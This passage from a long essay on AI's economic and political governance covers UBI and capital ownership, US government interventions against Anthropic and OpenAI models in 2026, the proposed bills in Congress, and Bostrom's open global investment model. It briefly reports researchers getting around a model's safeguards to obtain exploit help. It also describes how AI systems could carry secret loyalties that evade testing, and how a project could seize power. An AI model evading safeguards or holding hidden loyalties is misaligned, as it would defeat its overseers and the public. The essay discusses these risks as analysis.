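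The real negative income tax has a similar appeal because it costs little while most people have decent jobs, and its payments grow automatically if wages fall. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, also looked for policies that would work in several scenarios, including some with a much larger capital share. The main weakness of the negative income tax is financing, because if the government funds it by taxing wages, it loses revenue just as more people need help.

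Korinek and Lockwood suggest changing the tax base in stages. Governments now rely heavily on taxing labour. As labour's share of income falls, they could rely more on consumption taxes, which also reach people who live on dividends. If machines eventually used most of the economy's output to build more machines, there would be too little human consumption to tax, and governments would have to rely mainly on taxing capital.

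The DeepMind paper used multiple AI agents to evaluate the policies automatically. This method can apply the same criteria to many combinations of policy and scenario with little effort, and researchers can rerun it with different weights to see whether the ranking holds. But AI agents have mostly learned from the same economic literature, so when five of them agree, they may not have reached that conclusion independently. They also cannot observe whether the couple would look for work, or whether a legislature would keep the scheme after an election.

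A field trial could answer the question about work, but it could not recreate an economy without jobs. The ratings are best read as organised judgments that other economists can dispute one by one, and a high score does not show that a policy works.

### Income or ownership

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) of the research group Epoch AI sort the proposals by how much control over capital they give people, not by how much they pay. A UBI is near the bottom of their scale, just above philanthropy. UBI recipients get a share of the income, but they influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. A negative income tax belongs in the same place.

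A sovereign wealth fund ranks higher because the state can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Sanders's proposed fund would be an aggressive example. Universal basic capital goes further by giving shares directly to citizens, who receive the dividends and cast the votes.

The order can change. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a fund that uses its votes under democratic direction might give citizens more real influence than millions of small shareholders who never coordinate. Capital accounts can also hold shares without votes, which provide ownership but hardly any control.

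A government could instead pay cash and let people choose whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why this might not be enough. People used to living on wages may save too little. One person's decision not to own shares also affects everyone else if it lets a few owners gain political power. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than small savers and enter private markets that are closed to them. But a family that cannot pay for heating this winter needs cash more than shares. A sensible scheme would provide a minimum income first and build up ownership alongside it.

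### When workers can no longer strike

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) worry about what would make the powerful keep any such promise. They expect companies to freeze entry-level hiring and then replace staff at progressively higher levels. An earlier essay that became part of the series, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that AI which replaces labour would weaken society's incentives to care about people and make existing powers more effective and more entrenched.

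The name refers to the resource curse. A government funded by taxes on workers has a practical reason to keep them educated and healthy, and workers can strike if it mistreats them. Oil states need their people less, and many have neglected or repressed them. If AI provided most of a state's income, its rulers might need their citizens as little as some rulers of oil states do.

Norway found oil and remained a generous democracy, so the resource curse is not inevitable. Trammell and Ho also note that nearly every developed country supports large numbers of people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. They think such support could, in principle, continue indefinitely. But pensioners vote in countries where most adults still work, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old. Those conditions might not hold if almost everyone depended on a few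 owners of machines.

A negative income tax or a UBI would be the easiest to cut, because a legislature could reduce the payment in a single budget. Money in a sovereign wealth fund is harder to take away, though a government that controls the fund could divert it. Shares that individuals own have more protection, since the rich rely on the same property laws and might hesitate to weaken them. But a government could tax the dividends heavily, or companies could issue new shares that dilute the old ones.

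Trammell and Ho consider an extreme version of the idea, in which each citizen owns some equipment and has a kill switch for it. People could then withdraw their machines much as workers now withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho recognise the immense risk of adding destruction mechanisms to critical infrastructure. The threat to withdraw machines would work only if the other owners could not quickly build replacements.

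None of these schemes would be safe from someone who used AI to seize political power, so they cannot replace checks on governments and companies. Under ordinary political pressure, though, individual ownership would probably last longer than a cash payment, which is a reason to distribute some ownership while workers still have the leverage to demand it.

### Dario Amodei's proposals

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more gradual response in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants better data on job losses, tax incentives for companies that keep their staff, and wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If the insurance covered half the loss, someone who went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would receive $10,000 a year. The tax incentives would be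 less efficient, because companies would also collect them for workers they never intended to dismiss.

If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, Amodei would consider a UBI or universal capital accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that he would pay for a UBI by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. He did not propose giving the public votes in those companies. It is unclear which companies are "relevant", and this matters because strong competition could make AI cheap and send most of the profits to the businesses that use it. Owners normally pay no capital gains tax until they sell, and founders can hold their shares for decades.

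In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), Amodei says that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity". In the example of the country whose income doubles, revenue would rise from about 25 to 39 if the government taxed wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. Amodei is right that growth helps, but revenue would fall from 25 to under 20 percent of national income, and the government would have many more people to support.

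In a framework published with the essay, Anthropic offered to help fund the policies it recommends and announced $350 million of further investments, about $1 for each American. That sum includes its $200 million for economic research, which will pay for policy trials and evaluation.

Several people shaping this debate work for companies that would pay the taxes. Jacobs and Imas are at Google DeepMind, although the DeepMind Institute, which published their essay, says its pieces should not be read as Google's official view. Anton Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia, also belongs to the Anthropic Institute. He said in his Bank of England keynote, *Transformative AI* (Korinek 2026), that his views were his own.

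These ties do not make the economics wrong, and Amodei has called for a tax on his own industry. But a negative income tax or a UBI would leave the companies' owners in charge, so researchers with no stake in those companies should also compare schemes that would shift control away from the owners.

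## The United States government's power over private models in 2026

The US government held no stake in Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026, but it barred Anthropic's models from military systems, made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from the public, and delayed the general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Congress had passed no law giving the president authority specifically over AI models. Officials relied on laws about suppliers and exports, or made requests.

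### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

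Under Hegseth's wording, the law would set the only limits, and no US statute bans autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's policy on them is a directive that it can rewrite.

On March 3, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Anthropic learned of this by email the next day, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. But government lawyers told a court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

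The Pentagon had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to go to two courts. One of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a company 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed its petition on March 9. It challenged the use of the other law in a federal district court.

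District judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic in August. She wrote that the government could not impose sweeping penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She doubted that officials feared sabotage. They had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and they were still discussing work with its newest model.

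The appeals court was more deferential to the government. In April it refused to suspend the ban, MeriTalk reported, because it thought the risk of judges managing military procurement during a war outweighed the financial harm to one company. On September 25 it upheld the ban by two votes to one. Lin's ruling concerned the other law, so Claude stayed out of the Pentagon's systems. The technology industry association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision broadened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain.

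The Pentagon had a reasonable point about accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they did not elect Amodei to decide which lawful operations may go ahead, and they cannot remove him. However, Anthropic was refusing a sale, and the Pentagon could buy from its competitors. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

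A company's refusal to sell gives it a veto over military policy only if no other supplier can replace it. As long as several companies can do the work, the government loses little by respecting a refusal and has no good reason to punish one.

### An order for voluntary early access

In April, Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

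Developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, and it gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have used the order to require licences, because it cited no statute that would allow this.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that major developers could decline to take part and that the order did not define a covered model. Agencies had until August 1 to fill in the details, but they intervened twice before then.

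### The export controls of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

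Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw.

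Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the shutdown took almost no capability away from attackers.

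The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence and takes effect without public rule-making. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

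The legal basis was shaky. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who receives a model's weights has clearly received the technology, but a Fable user receives only answers while the weights stay on a server. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department had classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said that potential access was not a release.

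The department's best reply is that access to a model could gradually give away the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. The rule on releases to foreigners exempts the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

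Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it helps someone build a cyberweapon. But the letter covered whole models and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, but Anthropic negotiated instead. The export control statute exempts these decisions from the law that courts usually apply when reviewing agency actions, so a challenger has to argue that the department broke the Constitution or exceeded its powers. A lawsuit could also have taken longer than the ban lasted.

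The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a standard vague enough to cover almost anything, saying officials had been ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's new safeguard blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government more than the voluntary order had asked for: wider early access to its models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for tests.

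Kessler told the committee that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, assesses the risks. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Even excellent safeguards might be inadequate for a very dangerous model, and outsiders cannot judge whether these are adequate without a published assessment.

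Amazon's role in this is also awkward because it is Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and competitor. Companies should report dangerous flaws in one another's models, but rivals have a reason to exaggerate those flaws when the government has no published standard for acting on the reports.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

In June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

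OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26 and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a wider launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model broadly the next day, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported.

This delay is some evidence against the theory that the administration was only pursuing a grudge against Anthropic. It also shows that a government request can achieve a lot when it comes two weeks after a shutdown. Kessler made the threat explicit in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

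### A licensing system without published rules

| Action | Legal power | Who decided | What the government published | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Claude in Pentagon systems | Two procurement laws | Hegseth | Its reasons, largely through litigation | Anthropic, in two courts |
| Early access to models | An executive order citing no AI statute | Trump, with the NSA director choosing the models | The order, but not the framework | Nobody, under the order itself |
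| Withdrawal of Fable and Mythos | Export control law | The Commerce Department | Nothing at first | Anthropic, on narrow grounds |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None | Two White House offices | No formal decision | Nobody, because OpenAI had agreed |

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a "de facto involuntary" system of preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes it as the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted after the launch and without agreed thresholds.

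The description fits the most powerful models, though two interventions in one month do not show that officials approve every release. A normal licensing agency publishes its tests, explains refusals and lets applicants appeal, whereas the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret.

In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the testing framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters outside America because a rule against such sharing would leave other countries to discover a model's dangers after its release. The British government's AI Security Institute, for example, had tested Fable's safeguards before launch. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on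 AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still withholding information about the framework.

### The choice between company and state control

The security case for state control is strong. A company earns money from releasing a model, while hospitals and banks may be harmed if criminals use it. The government also has intelligence about attackers that no company has. Even Conner accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly in June. Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models days before the letter arrived.

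The argument from accountability is weaker when the government acts in secret, because voters cannot judge a decision they do not know about. Conner describes how a president could abuse the system. Before an election, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model and deny the Democrats the same access. It could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner does not say that either has happened, but under a secret framework the public might never find out.

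A power to stop a model is also less dangerous than a power to use it. A government that can only block releases can cause delay and favour some companies over others, but it cannot force a company to help it watch or attack anyone. The Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to accept its orders. A president who could both block Anthropic's sales to everyone else and compel it to serve the military on any terms would have far more power than either law gives alone.

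### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why it would be dangerous for one person to control both an army and advanced AI. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

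AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Someone who helps build those systems could give them a secret loyalty that testers miss, and the systems could pass it on to later models they help develop. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons, as if it had a huge, secret staff of experts.

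Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that companies and governments agree on rules that AI systems must follow, including obeying the law and refusing to help anyone seize power. Auditors would check the systems for secret loyalties, and armed forces would buy AI from several developers so that no single developer could control all of their AI. Legislatures, courts and other independent bodies would also get access to capable systems, which would make it harder for one group to keep a decisive advantage.

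This argument is about what could happen, as no army yet depends on AI to this extent. But the danger could come from a chief executive as much as from a president, so nationalising the companies would not remove it. Anthropic's contractual ban on autonomous warfare was a crude form of the check the paper recommends. A better check would be a law that binds both the general who uses the system and the company that could secretly alter it.

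In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) fear that a state could become too weak as well as too strong. They build on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society keep each other in check. AGI could push a country out of the corridor towards despotism by letting officials monitor everyone in real time. It could also give private groups enough power to overwhelm the state, which would then struggle to keep order or protect rights.

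Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment helped democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. So Drago and Laine's worry about rulers who no longer need workers applies to protests as well as strikes, especially if machines can control crowds.

In June, the US government had two models turned off worldwide with one letter, which showed that it still had power over American AI companies. But the letter did not affect Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. A government can therefore have too much power over the companies that obey it and still be unable to stop the same capability from spreading elsewhere.

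### Who would decide under the bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to write these powers into law, but none of the proposals had become law by early December. The three main bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ mostly in what happens when the regulator has not acted.

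| Proposal | If officials do nothing | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The company can release it | The regulator |
| MONITOR Act | The model stays unreleased | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The company can release it | The regulator, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | The company can release it | A court, at the government's request |
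| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody may build superintelligence or certain precursors | Congress, through the ban itself |

Suppose experts think a new model has a 10 percent chance of enabling a catastrophe. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and a 10 percent chance might well not be enough. The Next Web reported in October that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

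The revised FRONTIER Act leaves companies the most discretion, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The liability rule would give those third parties a right of their own, which none of the government's actions in 2026 did. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time at the present pace of AI development.

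A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would take the decision whether to build superintelligence away from companies and regulators by outlawing it. The bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason argued in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the list would cover existing systems. If so, companies would have to withdraw products that people already use, though much of the bill's effect would depend on how the new department interpreted the list.

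The proposals have also moved away from overriding state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) judged an early draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state AI laws. Their FRONTIER Act of July was narrower and, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Transformer reports that none of the three main bills would now override stronger state laws, but that Anthropic's draft would override some. The company has promised to rewrite that part.

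State laws are useful here partly because state officials do not work for the president. A regulator in the Commerce Department would answer to the secretary of commerce, as the export control bureau does now. Moving the power into a statute would therefore change little unless the statute required the regulator to publish its reasons and defend them in court.

Fable shows why it is difficult to decide when a court should review a government shutdown of a model. Under the MONITOR Act, Anthropic would have needed approval before June 9, so the government would not have had to take a model away from people already using it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to persuade a judge before shutting Fable down. That would have protected customers from losing the model over a minor flaw, but criminals could exploit a flaw within hours, and a judge could take weeks to understand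 it.

Congress could let the regulator suspend a model immediately but have the suspension end after two weeks unless a judge extended it. Conner proposes a similar temporary power to restrict a model, combined with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the president.

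## Open global investment and other ways to share AI between countries

In June 2026, a letter from the US government led to the shutdown of two AI models worldwide, and Senator Sanders's proposed fund would pay only people in the United States. People elsewhere have no vote on either. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025), the philosopher who first suggested the Windfall Clause, proposes that private companies go on building AGI while people and governments everywhere buy their shares, which would give them a vote. The country where a company is based would set safety rules and promise not to seize the company.

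### How the model works

In Bostrom's fullest example, one American company, AGI Corp, lists on a stock exchange and sells its shares widely, so that individuals, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds in many countries can buy them. Rival powers may buy too, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit all of humanity would also hold a significant stake.

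The host government can block an unsafe product or stop the company from developing stronger models. In return for investors' trust, it promises not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. The company could also put data centres in several countries, where the host could not easily seize them.

An investor's share of the profits need not match their share of the votes. Bostrom imagines Class A shares with one vote each, Class B with ten and Class C with a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A. Classes B and C might be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with Class C going to founders and other key parties. He does not say how many shares each class would have, so the share counts below are invented.

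| Class | Votes per share | Shares (millions) | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 | 90.1% | 8.3% |
| B | 10 | 100 | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| C | 1,000 | 10 | 0.9% | 83.3% |

In this case, the world's investors would get most of the money and the founders would keep nearly all the control. Bostrom would prefer to spread both widely, but the model also allows the result in the table.

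Open global investment also allows either one company or several to develop the AI, and Bostrom doesn't favour either option. If there were only one, the government might subsidise it, limit its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors. A single developer could pause to fix a safety problem without losing a race. Competition between several developers would push prices down, and none would have as much power as a single developer would.

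### Bostrom's criteria

Bostrom lists a dozen aims for AI governance, including democratic oversight, national security, safety and a fair division of the benefits. He accepts that no arrangement can achieve them all. He adds that any arrangement must remain stable while AI is changing the world around it, and that those now in power must want to adopt and keep it.

He thinks open global investment does well here because it relies on property law, which courts have long experience of enforcing, and because today's AI industry already roughly resembles it. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend the company instead of attacking it or racing against it. He offers the model for comparison with others and says he is not strongly convinced it is right.

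Requiring powerful people to agree to a plan strongly favors plans that change little. Their agreement is a reasonable test of whether a plan will happen, since the United States stayed out of the seabed treaty when it disliked the terms, but it doesn't show that the plan is fair.

### A national project

Under a national project, the state would own the most advanced AI and direct the people building it, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Bostrom cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which an American project races a similar Chinese one, as an example of this thinking.

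The main attractions of a government-run project are secrecy and control. A government could vet every employee, protect the model from theft and order a pause without worrying about the share price. No founder would become a trillionaire, and voters could, in principle, remove the politicians in charge.

Bostrom doubts that voters would have much influence over an American government AI project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, who had been vice president, learned of it after Franklin Roosevelt's death. Even a perfectly democratic American project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people, and other countries would have more reason to race against it than against a company they partly owned. Taxpayers would also have to pay far more than they did for the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion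 in today's money. Anthropic's future leases alone come to more than ten times the inflation-adjusted figure.

### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states. They fund it roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on its governing council. A "CERN for AGI" could belong to a group of allies or to nearly every country.

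An international laboratory modelled on CERN would be the fairest of these arrangements between states, because a small member would have the same vote as a large one. China might also find it more acceptable than an American company. But CERN publishes its results and does no military work, so it has little reason to fear spies. A laboratory building AGI would have to protect its AI models from theft while employing people from all over the world, some of whom might have diplomatic protection. Bostrom also doubts that it could work as fast as a company. Member governments would have to pay for it, and the existing AI companies would probably oppose it.

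One vote per country is not one vote per person, either. Luxembourg would have as much say as India.

### A consortium like Intelsat

Intelsat was an organisation of governments, based in Washington, that built a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members invested in it, earned a return and voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use of the system. It also had an assembly in which each country had one vote. The United States began in 1964 with about 61 percent of the votes. A permanent agreement in the 1970s capped each member's share at 40 percent. Intelsat later became a private company.

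Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favors this model. It argues that most of the benefit would come from giving an international project a monopoly on building AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because it let the strongest member start with a majority and lose it later.

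But the United States had a reason to accept this, because a satellite telephone network becomes more useful when other countries join and callers can reach more people. AGI would be useful to its owner even if nobody else had it, so the leading country would gain less from admitting partners and might never agree to give up its majority.

Bostrom sees Intelsat as the closest of the three alternatives to his own proposal. The main difference is that his would let private individuals invest alongside governments. He hopes that rich and influential investors, including Americans, would defend the project if the US government tried to seize it. Governments would also need to contribute less money. He concedes that many countries might consider an official partnership more dignified than buying shares in a foreign company, and that the United States would probably tax their profits less under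 a treaty.

| Model | Owners | Who votes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Shareholders anywhere | Holders of voting shares, under the host's laws | Mostly private investors |
| National project | One state | Its officials | Its taxpayers |
| CERN | Member states | Each member equally | Members, by national income |
| Intelsat | Member states | Members, largely by investment | Members, who expect a return |

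None of these would stop a country from building its own AGI, just as Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union and its allies from setting up a rival called Intersputnik. A monopoly would need a separate agreement in which every capable country gave up its own projects, and Bostrom sees little political will for that. If that changed, he adds, countries might be able to use the same agreement to give a company the monopoly.

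### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for international ownership of a dangerous technology is an American proposal from 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A group of government advisers concluded that inspections would not be enough to stop other countries from building them, because the same mines and plants could supply power stations or weapons. They proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the plants.

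Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added that the authority must be able to punish violators without any country being able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

The Soviet Union instead wanted to ban the weapons first and set up controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto, since America and its friends could have outvoted it in the authority. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949.

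Better terms might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. But the terms gave him an easy reason to refuse. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its research while the United States kept its weapons, in return for a share in an authority it could not influence. An AI treaty that required China to close its laboratories while an American-led project continued would have the same fault.

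Open global investment doesn't require any country to disarm, so countries don't have to agree on who goes first. China could buy 5 percent of an American company one year and another 5 percent the next without making any military concessions. But owning the shares would not protect it from an American army that used the company's AI.

### What the poorer half of the world would own

If people buy shares in AI companies in proportion to their wealth, the poor will own very little of them. The *World Inequality Report 2026* puts the poorer half of the world's adults at about 2 percent of all wealth. Suppose the AI companies are worth $14 trillion in total, as Sanders estimates. The poorer half, about 2.8 billion people, would own $280 billion of that, or $100 each. The richer half would own about $4,900 each. The true gap would be wider, since poor families hold less of their wealth in shares.

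The companies could give a fraction *g* of their shares to all adults equally, with people buying the rest in proportion to wealth as before. The poorer half would then get half of the gifted shares and 2 percent of the others, or 0.5*g* + 0.02(1 − *g*) of the total.

| Gift | Recipients | Poorer half's stake | Average for each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% | $100 |
| 10% of shares | All adults | 6.8% | $340 |
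| 10% of shares | The poorer half only | 11.8% | $590 |
| 50% of shares | All adults | 26% | $1,300 |

A gift of a tenth of the shares would more than triple the poorer half's stake. This would be a worldwide version of the universal basic capital described in Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI*. The sums are still small, since $340 of shares paying 2 percent would bring in about $7 a year. The gift would matter only if AI made the companies many times more valuable, which is also when being left out would matter most.

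Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, but compares this with realistic alternatives such as an American national project, in which they would have none. He estimates that the ownership of shares worldwide has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. An American project in which all Americans had equal stakes would be more unequal by this measure, at about 0.96.

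The comparison leaves out who gains. According to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, roughly one in ten American families owns nothing or owes more than it owns, which places these families in the poorer half of the world by wealth. If every American had an equal stake in a national project, the world's poorer half would own roughly a tenth of it or more, compared with 2 percent under open investment. All of these owners would live in one rich country, and many of them earn far more than a farmer in Malawi. Still, open investment is not clearly better if the aim is to help people without savings.

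Bostrom also suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of the poor. This would work, but buying 10 percent of $14 trillion would cost $1.4 trillion, or about seven or eight years of official aid from all rich countries. If the companies gave the shares away instead, their existing shareholders would bear the cost, and they would have to agree or be compelled.

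Bostrom's most optimistic reply concerns a future in which AI lets people settle space. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 percent, everyone alive could have ten solar systems. The arithmetic is right, since a galaxy of 100 billion stars divided among eight billion people is about 12 stars each. Bostrom does not rely on this reply, because such wealth may never come, people may become less generous, and some people want more than their neighbours however much they have.

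### Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 came close to the first step of Bostrom's model. Investors in many countries could buy a stake in a leading AI company, but the founders can outvote all of them with their single share. Foreign investors such as pension funds can therefore profit from Anthropic but cannot block its decisions.

Bostrom answers that other countries would have influence beyond their shares. They could regulate AI products sold in their markets, put pressure on Washington, or as a last resort seize data centres on their territory. These powers are real, but they don't depend on owning shares, and a poor country with few data centres and customers has little such power.

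He notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. He compares them to elected representatives, who also make decisions for other people. This comparison is generous, because savers usually pick an index fund for its low fees and cannot vote out its managers over their decisions about AI.

His better argument is that both the company and the host government could refuse to build or release a dangerous system, whereas a government that owned the project would need only its own consent. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that this second veto is worth having, but it could fail if the company and the government wanted the same thing, or if one became much stronger than the other.

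Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, raise its own army and disarm every other power. Shareholders' votes would then count only as far as that project chose to honour them. Bostrom intends his open global investment model for the period before that point, and hopes wide ownership would reduce conflict during it.

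Readers of the paper on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection. One had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because they feared adding to the risk of human extinction. This reader found it hard to accept a plan that would legitimise enormous fortunes for founders and early investors who had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that the founders and investors had followed the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He would allow higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percent tax on gains above $1 trillion. Someone who gained $3 trillion would then pay an extra $200 billion and keep most of the rest.

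That is a fair defence of investors who obeyed the law. People who bore the risk of extinction without being asked have less reason to accept it, and a 10 percent surcharge would not satisfy many of them.

### Seizure by the host country

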